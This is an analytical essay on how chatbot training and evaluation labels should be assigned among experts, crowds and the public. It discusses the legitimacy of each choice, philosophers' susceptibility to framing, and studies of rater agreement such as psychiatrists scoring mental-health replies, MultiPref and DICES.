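Coyne recommends splitting labelling into separate dimensions and choosing labellers suited to each. Company staff would judge style, people with relevant knowledge would judge factual accuracy, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, and representatives of the public would decide how the model handles political controversy.

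Consider again the chatbot that told a sleepless, hopeless user that they mattered and could talk to family or a doctor. Instead of asking whether this reply is good, weak or harmful, a developer following Coyne might ask four questions:

- Clinicians would judge whether the reply responds adequately to signs of suicide risk.
- People who have been through a similar crisis would say whether they would have found it dismissive.
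- Company staff would decide whether the tone suits the product.
- A representative sample of the public would decide whether a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI in such a conversation.

This is clearly better than the single label. Carla's objection now counts against the reply only on disclosure and doesn't make it look clinically dangerous. Ben's worry that the user might close the chat is a prediction that researchers could test. Some of the original disagreement disappears because the raters were answering different questions.

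But the clinicians' question is only partly factual. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed in stable ways about what a safe reply looks like, so the developer would still have to decide which psychiatrists to ask. Deciding which group should answer each question also takes judgment. Coyne assigns to the public the question of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne's reason is that a refusal raises issues of democratic legitimacy. A developer could reasonably give the question to fact-checkers instead, and the chatbot might then behave differently.

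The developer must also combine the answers. Suppose an alternative reply first says it comes from an AI and gives a hotline number, but is rather cold. The raters score both replies from 1 to 5.

| | Original reply | Alternative reply |
|---|---|---|
| Response to suicide risk | 3 | 4 |
| Warmth | 5 | 2 |
| Disclosure | 1 | 5 |
| Average with equal weights | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Average with half the weight on warmth | 3.50 | 3.25 |

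The alternative wins if the weights are equal, but the original wins if warmth counts for half. Coyne acknowledges the problem but notes that a single overall label also contains weights, though they are hidden. He suggests choosing the weights through one of the same three roles. That is reasonable, but someone must then decide which role applies, and in practice the company will.

### The case for one accountable expert

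In *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies let one expert define quality. They call this person a "benevolent dictator", who can take advice but has the final say. A company whose chatbot offers mental health support might choose a psychologist, and one whose software analyses contracts might choose a lawyer.

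A single decision-maker avoids conflicting labels and long arguments over them. Husain and Shankar also argue that experts know more than they can write down, so handing the work to outsiders with a rubric loses some of that knowledge. Reviewers' standards also tend to change as they see more examples. One person can revise a definition and relabel the affected items the same day, while a large pool would need new instructions. When a company uses several raters, their guide recommends calibrating the raters and having the expert settle any remaining disputes and record the reasons.

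This advice is about evaluating whether a particular product does its job, not about what values a general-purpose model should have. In one of the guide's examples, an agent that cancels orders should pick the right order and wait for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. Husain and Shankar present their advice as opinions about what works in most cases, and they make an exception for companies that work across several fields or cultures. They also say that a team that seems to need five experts to judge one interaction may have made its product too broad. A general chatbot answers questions about medicine, law, religion and grief, so by this test it is far too broad for one expert.

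A better argument for using one expert to shape a general model is accountability. Coyne notes that the developer remains responsible in the extension role, whereas the other roles give it some excuse for not interfering. If a named person set the standard for replies about suicide, journalists, regulators and bereaved families know whom to question, which is harder when the standard is an average of 3,000 anonymous labels. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, although this mainly supports their control over style.

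However, an accountable expert can still be wrong. A psychologist may know how people at risk react when a chatbot urges them to see a doctor. But whether the chatbot should keep urging someone who has clearly said no depends partly on how much autonomy matters, and a psychology degree doesn't obviously qualify anyone to decide that for everyone else.

### Whether anyone is an expert in values

If there are experts in values, professional moral philosophers are plausible candidates. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather information and think, can be a moral expert. Psychologists can test whether irrelevant details change such a person's answers, although they have no list of correct answers to compare them with.

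Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. Their larger experiment, in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

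Participants read two versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death saves five others from a runaway boxcar. In one version, someone flips a switch that diverts the boxcar towards the one person. In the other, someone either pushes a person into its path or drops them there through a trapdoor. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated the two actions as equally good or bad when they read the switch version first, and 56 percent did when they read it second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The difference between the two groups' shifts could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the ethicists' training made them less sensitive to the order.

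Wording also affected participants' choices. They chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One option would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79 percent took the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32 percent when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent.

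Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took at least nearly twice as long, but the order and wording of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they already had stable views were no less affected. In the 2012 experiment, the order of the cases also changed which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, but in the 2015 experiment it made no clear difference.

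Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, objects to the earlier experiments because philosophers already know the trolley problem, so they face a different task from people reading it for the first time. Rini also points out that experts might have the same distorted first reactions as everyone else but use them better, by discarding the shaky ones and building theories on judgments that stay the same over time. The 2015 results weaken the objection about familiarity, since philosophers who knew the cases were no less affected. Philosophers might still reach better conclusions after months of work on an argument. But labeling hundreds of replies mostly means giving quick reactions to one case after another, which is more like these experiments than like writing philosophy.

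*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later study by Horvath and Wiegmann, is slightly more favourable to philosophers. It tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing influenced both groups overall, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. In one scenario, about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, describing the result as saving or killing influenced only the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that this effect would not remain significant after a correction for testing five scenarios. They conclude that nobody can tell by reflection alone where philosophers will have an advantage.

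These experiments make it hard to justify giving an ethicist sole control of value-laden labels on the grounds of superior judgment. But they used artificial puzzles, and they don't show that all moral judgments are equally good or cast doubt on what a psychologist knows about suicide. If one expert labels every reply in a single pass, the effects of reading order end up in the dataset, so the expert should relabel a sample in a different order. A developer with many raters can give each of them a different random order, and most of the effect will average out.

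### Legitimacy

If nobody can prove which values are correct, perhaps the people affected by a model should choose its values. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine this argument in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. Deep disagreement leaves people unsure what is right, so a developer can't defend a controversial rule by showing that it is true. A democratic procedure might justify the rule politically instead.

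Their main example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its designers object to meat. If everyone has to shop through this assistant, the designers are forcing their values on other people. If users can easily switch to another assistant or buy the meat themselves, the designers aren't coercing them, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. The case for democratic control is therefore much stronger for a model that people can't avoid than for one product among many. This also means that a developer could answer the objection without changing its raters, as long as users had real alternatives with different values.

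Democratic procedures also have difficulties. Someone must first choose the voting rules, and people who reject those rules have no obvious reason to accept the result. Principles that everyone accepts may be too general to guide a chatbot through a difficult conversation. Steingrüber and Baum note that supporters of democracy who appeal to Condorcet's theorem must assume that value questions have correct answers, although they began by doubting this. The theorem could apply equally to a majority vote among experts.

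Experts can also account for disagreement with a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which Steingrüber and Baum cite from the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord. The decision-maker gives each moral view a probability, multiplies it by how good or bad an action is on that view, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Carla is right about disclosure. On her view, saying nothing is 10 points worse than disclosing. On the rival view it is 2 points better, because the conversation feels more natural. Relative to disclosing, saying nothing scores 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 2 = −1.6, so the expert should favour disclosure despite thinking that Carla is probably wrong. But the expert chose the probabilities and the points, so people who reject them have no more reason than before to accept the label.

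Size alone does not make a rater pool democratic. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that neither crowdsourcing nor RLHF makes a model's answers to contested moral questions legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for building values into a model, and a developer can use them with values chosen by experts or by the public. Both points count against a company that describes labels from whichever crowdworkers were available as public input. The argument from legitimacy supports using a representative sample whose decisions the company has agreed to follow.

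### What affected people know

Another argument for plurality is that some people notice harms that others miss. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position affects what they can know. Someone who once told a helpline about suicidal thoughts and then had the police come to their home may see a danger in "please contact emergency services" that a panel of clinicians overlooks. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) warn that AI developers often hide or remove disagreement, and that the resulting uniformity can especially harm marginalized groups.

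This argument supports diversity rather than matching the population. If 5 percent of people have the relevant experience and three random raters label each reply, only 14 percent of replies will have at least one rater with that experience. Only 0.7 percent will have two or more, so a majority vote would almost never reflect what they know. A representative pool of a thousand raters would include about fifty such people, but they would still be outvoted whenever the others saw no problem. To act on this argument, a developer has to recruit affected people deliberately and use their labels without averaging them with everyone else's.

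Defenders of the single expert can reasonably reply that affected people can tell the expert what they know, and the expert can then label accordingly. Twenty interviews might teach the expert more than twenty thousand labels, because labels don't include reasons. This works if the expert asks the right people and believes them. Coyne cites the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, which covers cases where people give someone's testimony too little credit because of who that person is. If affected people labeled at least some replies themselves, the developer could check whether the expert had understood them. Affected people also disagree with each other, so one or two of them can't speak for the rest.

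### Reasonable disagreement

Some writers value a range of views even where nobody has special knowledge. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse despite their different beliefs, rather than the true moral principles. Perspectivists, researchers including Federico Cabitza, apply a similar idea to data and want datasets to keep each rater's answer instead of one supposedly correct label.

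In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve genuine differences between raters as an end in itself (the meaning of *Selbstzweck*), not just to improve a model. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30 percent of examples. Error accounted for less than a quarter of those disagreements, so a developer who treated all of them as error would be wrong about most.

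Not every difference in values should affect how a model behaves. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that people's preferences can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating, and treats them as evidence about how a model should behave, not as the final standard. If a fifth of raters see nothing wrong with a racist joke, their labels are worth recording, but that doesn't mean the chatbot should tell the joke to a fifth of its users. Someone has to separate reasonable disagreement from prejudice, which is itself a value judgment. Variation in labels also doesn't seem to be an end in itself. Fair treatment is presumably what matters, and clearer instructions can lead raters to agree without treating anyone unfairly.

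A chatbot also has to give one reply at a time. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions. A developer could similarly train on a single decision about disclosure while keeping Carla's label and her reasons on file. This wouldn't help her now, but it would let the developer or a critic reopen the decision later. Xu and colleagues accept that preserving disagreement costs more.

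Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough on their own, and they divide the work into three steps: identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. Experts and affected people both have a good claim to identify reasons, because each group can notice some that the other misses. Experts have a much weaker claim to decide how heavily honesty about being an AI should weigh against a comforting tone. Steingrüber and Baum leave open who should take which step and expect the answer to vary with what the model is for.

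## Studies of agreement among experts, trained teams and crowds

Dividing the work between experts and the public makes sense only if each group gives reasonably stable answers. The simplest check is to ask one person the same question twice.

### One rater on two occasions

If raters change their own labels from one week to the next, fixed differences in values can't explain all the disagreement between them. Researchers rarely check for such changes. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. More than half of those dealt with machine translation.

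In the paper's own test, crowdworkers labelled 50 items from each of four tasks, then labelled the same items again two weeks later. Sixteen people finished both rounds.

| Task | Matched another rater | Matched own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Is this post offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is this text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
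| Does this phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People changed about a quarter of their labels. Even the most consistent person matched their own earlier labels only 81.5 percent of the time, and the least consistent did so 67.5 percent of the time, so a few careless workers can't account for the changes. Consistency didn't clearly differ between the tasks that look like matters of opinion and the two about language. People were least consistent about whether a text was positive, negative or objective, but they were more consistent about offensive posts than about whether one sentence follows from another.

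Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so labels in an ordinary dataset are probably steadier. The gap between the two columns still gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose everyone was equally torn about a post and would call it offensive 70 percent of the time. Two different raters would then agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and so would one rater labeling the post twice. Disagreement between raters suggests lasting differences only where it exceeds raters' disagreement with themselves. On the offensive posts, raters disagreed with each other 31.7 percent of the time and with themselves 25.6 percent. By this rough calculation, about four-fifths of the disagreement would have appeared even if all raters had the same standards.

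That four-fifths is not necessarily all due to carelessness. A rater torn between two considerations may read closely both times and decide differently, and some raters may have changed their minds permanently during the two weeks.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use both kinds of agreement to diagnose individual items. If raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item is probably subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, it is probably ambiguous or poorly labelled. To test this, two researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks had no clear relation to the agreement figures. Agreement between the two researchers was also low, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The diagnosis is still reasonable for a whole dataset, but it is not reliable enough to determine whether a particular label reflects a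 conviction.

Weak preferences seem especially unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their choices were so inconsistent for pairs where they had first called one reply only slightly better that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons. This removes noise, but it can also remove close trade-offs, such as the choice between a warm reply and one that discloses it comes from an AI. A developer with many raters could keep the weak preferences and average them.

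Experts can be inconsistent too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven plot functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times for each myth, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. Agreement between attempts (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later than before, which kappa treats as full disagreement.

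Plot functions aren't value judgments, and Shvets studied only one person. But that person had invented the seven categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes. A developer who hires a single expert to get a single standard should slip previously labeled items into later batches to check that the standard hasn't changed over the months.

Raters can be consistent over time and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how alike two AI replies were. They were highly consistent when they saw a pair again after a substantial delay with the replies in reverse order. But agreement between raters was low for similarity of meaning (alpha of 0.33) and better for similarity of form (0.61). These raters apparently had settled but different ideas of what it takes for two texts to mean the same thing. Adding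 more raters of the same kind, however careful, wouldn't remove that disagreement.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues looked for consistent differences among experts. They wrote mental health prompts that varied in clinical severity and in how openly the user described the problem. For example, one user with a drinking problem hints at an "elaborate" after-work routine, while another says outright that they are drinking far more than before. Four AI models each answered 90 prompts, for a total of 360 replies.

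Three certified psychiatrists then attended a 90-minute calibration session, where they discussed what each score meant and rated practice examples together. Afterward, each psychiatrist worked alone and scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Finally, the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes.

| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
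|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
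| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is in the "poor" band. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores brings the best factor, active listening, only to 0.556.

The low figures have different causes. On the two harm factors, most replies scored near the top of the scale. This narrow spread lowers the ICC even if no psychiatrist saw a danger that the others missed. On boundaries, the psychiatrists used different standards. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while rater A gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. The resulting gap between their averages explains the negative alpha.

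The interviews help explain the disagreement. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that couldn't. Rater B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and marked down cold or generic answers. Rater C thought about users from different cultures and circumstances, whom the chatbot knows nothing about. On boundaries, Rater C gave a high score only when the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while Rater A thought it enough if the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a conflict over values that neither averaging nor further discussion can resolve.

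But the scoring guide caused some of the disagreement. It required a "clear role statement" for a 4 on boundaries, so rater C was following it fairly literally and rater A was being generous. Its description of a 2 combined having no disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so a reply that had no disclaimer but stayed within its role had no obvious score. In prescriptive labelling this would be a reason to repair the guideline, and one extra sentence might have removed much of the difference between the scores. The psychiatrists could still have disagreed about whether chatbots ought to disclose what they are, but the scale didn't cover that question.

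Jafari and colleagues also make a mistake about rater C. They describe this psychiatrist as seeing the most potential harm, because C gave the highest scores on both harm factors, but in their guide a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. If C used the scale as written, C found the replies safer than the other two raters did and was strict mainly about disclosure and warmth, whereas the paper describes C as uniformly severe.

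Disagreement also varied with the subject. The researchers measured how far the three scores lay, on average, from their mean.

| What the reply might do | Average distance from the mean score |
|---|---|
| Reinforce hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Support suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Support self-harm | 0.566 |
| Go along with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforce hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encourage avoidance | 0.492 |
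| Support continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Reinforce obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
| Reinforce a distorted body image | 0.469 |
| Punish ADHD behaviour | 0.461 |

The psychiatrists disagreed more about the four most dangerous subjects than about the rest, which is worrying for anyone training a safety classifier on such labels. The paper's abstract ranks suicide and self-harm first for disagreement, although hallucinations scored marginally higher. The differences are modest. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is 0.137 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.024 to 0.256, and choosing ADHD for the comparison because it was the lowest of ten categories makes the result look firmer than it is.

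Disagreement also depended on which model wrote the replies. On boundaries, the average distance was 0.921 for GPT-5's replies and 0.758 for Grok-4's, the next highest. A reliability figure measured on one chatbot's replies may therefore not hold for another's, or for the same company's next model.

### What three raters can and cannot prove

Jafari and colleagues reasonably call their result an existence proof that three qualified psychiatrists with a shared scoring guide and a calibration session can still differ widely and consistently. A developer therefore can't assume that people with the right certificate will all apply the same standard.

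Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each outlook is. Since only one rater held each outlook, the study also can't distinguish a culturally informed approach to psychiatry from rater C's personal habits. The researchers chose psychiatrists with different specialties and orientations, so three picked at random might have agreed more. All three trained in the United States, so they might have agreed more than an international panel would.

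The study also has no repeat ratings, so it can't show how much of the disagreement was momentary noise. Across all the factors, about 73 percent of the variation in scores came from something other than differences between replies. Noise could account for a lot of that, judging by the crowdworkers who relabelled items after two weeks. It could explain much of the disagreement about relevance or correctness, though not the 332 identical scores for boundaries. The interviews don't resolve this because they took place after the rating, and people asked to explain their scores may give a principled reason for what was partly habit.

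A more convincing study would recruit perhaps twenty psychiatrists, ask them to state their approach before they saw any replies, and have them rate some replies twice. If those who shared an approach agreed with each other much more than with the rest, that would be strong evidence of distinct outlooks. Jafari and colleagues recommend recording each expert's approach in advance.

The general finding isn't surprising. The study cites field trials of the standard American manual of mental disorders, in which the kappa for clinicians' agreement on diagnoses ranged from 0.20 to 0.78. Those clinicians were assessing actual patients, while the psychiatrists in this study read a few paragraphs of text and had to imagine who was reading it. As rater B pointed out, two raters may imagine different people.

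### Why OpenAI's figures look higher

In an October 2025 post about how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported much higher agreement than Jafari and colleagues found. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations and agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, pairs of psychiatrists gave identical scores 32 to 38 percent of the time.

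These figures measure different things. Two people choosing among five scores have many more ways to differ than two people deciding whether a reply is acceptable. OpenAI's figure is also a raw percentage, so how to interpret it depends on how many of the replies were good. The table shows what that percentage would mean if the clinicians had made a yes-or-no judgment.

| Share of replies each clinician accepts | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
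|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The percentage alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's clinicians agreed much better than the three psychiatrists. They did if the replies were evenly split between acceptable and unacceptable, but they may have done hardly better if most replies were acceptable.

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, narrows the question further by having physicians judge whether a reply meets a specific written criterion, such as whether it clearly tells the user to get emergency care. Two physicians can agree that a reply does this while disagreeing about whether it should. The choice of criteria and their point values already includes many of the value judgments that the psychiatrists had to make themselves. Physician agreement therefore measures how clearly the criteria apply to replies, and is likely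 to exceed agreement about whether a reply is good overall.

### Whether written standards and training raise agreement

The hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues is still the best evidence that instructions can raise agreement. The people given a short definition didn't differ systematically from those giving their personal opinion in which posts they disagreed about. Raters apparently fill the gaps in a vague standard with their own views, which helps explain why detailed guidelines worked so much better than the short definition. Rater A and rater C may have done the same with the boundaries scale.

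A guideline's length matters less than whether it settles the cases raters disagree on. The psychiatrists' detailed guide described each of the five scores on every factor, but a 5 for empathy required "deep understanding and compassion", and each rater had to decide alone whether a paragraph showed that. Guidelines for a yes-or-no decision about hate speech can list what counts and what doesn't.

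Even good guidelines leave room for bias. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work on racial bias in hate speech labels, in which targeted prompts reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. They therefore recommend a varied group of raters for prescriptive work too. A varied team is more likely to notice a gap in a guideline, because its members will fill it in different ways.

The evidence on calibration sessions is weaker. The Spring Health clinicians described earlier and the three psychiatrists both discussed practice cases first, but the Spring Health group reached an alpha of 0.77 and the psychiatrists only 0.147 over all their factors. The Spring Health clinicians may have agreed more because they worked for the same company and had regular agreement checks. But the two studies also used different scales and conversations, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of calibration.

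A short training session with loose instructions produces middling agreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 33 computer science students an hour of interactive training and asked them to judge the "quality" of chatbot replies, which they deliberately left undefined. The 720 items came from Anthropic's early preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two students labelled each item, scoring both replies from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, choosing the better one.

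| Comparison | Same preference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, from their separate scores | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two students, from direct choices | 59% | 0.40 |
| One student, scores against direct choices | 60% | 0.50 |

Choosing between replies was hardly more reliable than scoring them. In Anand's study of AI raters, by contrast, direct comparison greatly increased the maximum reliability, although the task there was to rank whole systems over many questions. More surprisingly, as the last row shows, a student who scored the replies and later compared them directly reached the same verdict only 60 percent of the time, about as often as two different students using the same format. Only about a quarter of the items with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other.

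If two students disagree about values, such as whether a chatbot may joke about religion, they should disagree both when they score the replies and when they compare them. The small overlap suggests that much of the strong disagreement in this dataset came from the format or momentary uncertainty, and less from fixed convictions. With only two labels per item, though, chance would also reduce the overlap.

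Dsouza and Kovatchev found that kappa rose to 0.70 or more when they removed the 10 to 13 percent of items with the widest disagreement, and took this as a sign of good data. But removing the items people disagree on most will raise agreement in any dataset. If some of the removed items were about contested questions, a model trained on the rest learns nothing about those questions.

Annotators agree less on hard items, even with guidelines. For *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), annotators read prompts that people might send to a chatbot, wrote down what the user was trying to achieve, and judged whether the request was harmful. The researchers had picked prompts that their classifier was uncertain about, many of which hid the request inside a story or role-play. On the 225 prompts that more than one person labelled, kappa for the safe-or-harmful judgement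 was 0.55.

The new labels matched the dataset's original ones on only 72 percent of prompts, and most of the mismatches were on adversarial prompts. More than a quarter of the safety labels therefore depended on the labelling procedure. Ferrao and colleagues treat the new labels as the better ones. They may be right, since their annotators had to work out the user's purpose first, but a mismatch alone doesn't show which label is wrong.

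Raters can also come to agree by moving away from their earlier judgments. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective 250 texts were, and their first scores barely correlated with one another (between −0.24 and 0.15). When two of them scored the texts again, their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first scores. A developer who reported only the second round would show respectable agreement but not how far both raters had moved. Labels from before any calibration are therefore worth keeping.

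None of these studies randomly assigned some raters to a calibration session and others to work without one. Such an experiment would be inexpensive. Comparing the two groups' average scores as well as their agreement would show whether calibration only reduced noise or also moved the team towards its trainer's views.

### Experts and crowds on the same items

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines whether choosing experts or crowdworkers changes the labels, using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six AI models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of the items, although the makers of MultiPref had assumed that raters within each group don't vary.

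That makes it hard to say what the experts think as a group. When two raters disagree, there is no majority, so the analyst needs a rule for handling these cases. Depending on the rule, the experts and the crowd named opposite winners on 2.5 to 29.8 percent of items. Jha therefore uses only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. On these items, the two groups gave different labels 23.6 percent of the time, counting ties, and named opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Jha regards 9.2 percent as a minimum because these are probably the easier items.

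Ordinary variation between individuals could produce a disagreement rate as high as the one in MultiPref, so the rate doesn't show that expertise changes one label in eleven. Suppose experts and crowdworkers were exactly alike, and on every item each person had an 80 percent chance of preferring the more popular reply. A pair would agree on the popular reply with probability 0.64 and on the other with probability 0.04. Among items where both pairs were unanimous, they would pick opposite winners in (2 × 0.64 × 0.04) / 0.68² of cases, or 11 percent. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to compare one pair of experts with another, but MultiPref has only two experts per item.

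MT-Bench offers something close to that comparison, because recruited experts and the researchers who built the benchmark judged some of the same replies. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time. These two knowledgeable groups disagreed about as often as experts and crowdworkers did, which again suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences between individuals.

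The experts and the crowd probably differ somewhat. Switching from one to the other changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone should move a win rate by only about one point.

Despite shifts of this size, both groups ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order, and they also agreed on the order of the six models in MT-Bench. Jha argues that this was partly luck. Two of the MultiPref models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38 percent chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the items, at least one model changed rank in 28 percent of the samples. In a simulation with the same shifts but more closely spaced models, the chance that the ranking would change was 86 percent for ten models and over 99.9 percent for twenty.

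A crowd may do as well as experts for a company that only wants to know which of a few models people prefer. Individual labels are much less dependable. If a developer used them one at a time, for example to choose which replies to show staff as examples of good behaviour, the labels for about half the MultiPref items would depend on which expert assigned them. Using experts only for the close cases would not help, because the groups' labels differed about as often when one model was clearly better overall as when the two were evenly matched.

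Jha also tested three AI models as judges. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. One possible reason is that such models learn from crowdworkers' preference labels, but Jha couldn't test this without information about their training data. Noise in the judges' answers doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the judge whose answers changed most often had the largest gap.

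The judges' inconsistency was a bigger problem than their lean. When Jha swapped the order of the two replies, the judges reversed their verdicts on 44.6, 24.5 and 23.7 percent of items. In another test, one judge gave the same answer only 47.2 percent of the time when just the output format changed. An AI judge can be as inconsistent as the crowdworkers who relabelled items after two weeks, even without that gap.

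An older comparison found the opposite tendency. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave 209 pairs of replies to highly educated internal staff who had gone through several rounds of training, and to people hired from the general public. The two groups agreed on 70 percent of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5 percent. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to judge 85 of the pairs, mostly ones that had divided the groups. GPT-4 agreed with the trained staff on 64 percent and with the public group on 44 percent.

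Yan and colleagues cite the gap between the 64 percent and the earlier 70 percent as evidence that AI raters match experts less well than ordinary people do. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4 because its figure covers a selection of disputed pairs, while the public group's figure covers all 209. On the disputed pairs, GPT-4 was much closer to the trained staff than to the public.

The subject matter may explain why the AI rater agreed more with the experts here but more with the crowd in MultiPref. Yan and colleagues' prompts included mathematics, logic and tables, where trained staff can identify the correct answer and a capable model will often agree with them. A small trained group has an advantage on such questions that doesn't carry over to questions about tone or disclosure. A developer who reports that an AI judge "agrees with humans" should therefore state which humans it agrees with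 and on what kind of question.

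## Surveys of large and diverse rater pools

Some researchers build datasets like surveys, to show how opinion divides. They show the same items to dozens or hundreds of people and record who gave each answer. If they also list each rater's age, gender and country, a developer can check whether objections to a reply come mostly from one group.

What a model would learn from these answers depends on how the developer merges the labels and trains on them, so it would take a training experiment, not a survey, to show whether a gap of a few percentage points between groups changes how a chatbot behaves.

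### Chatbot conversations with 104 raters each

In *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) present ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the part they analyse most closely, 123 people in the United States all rated the same 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, formed by crossing three generations with four racial or ethnic groups. They dropped 19 people for poor work, which left 104 ratings of every conversation. Another part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 people in the US and India.

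A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any of the questions. Of all the ratings, 33 percent were "unsafe" and just over 60 percent were "safe".

A trust and safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label on 34 percent of conversations. The expert labelled 30 percent of conversations unsafe that the crowd considered safe, and the reverse was true for 4 percent. A developer who replaced the expert with this crowd's majority vote would therefore let through far more conversations.

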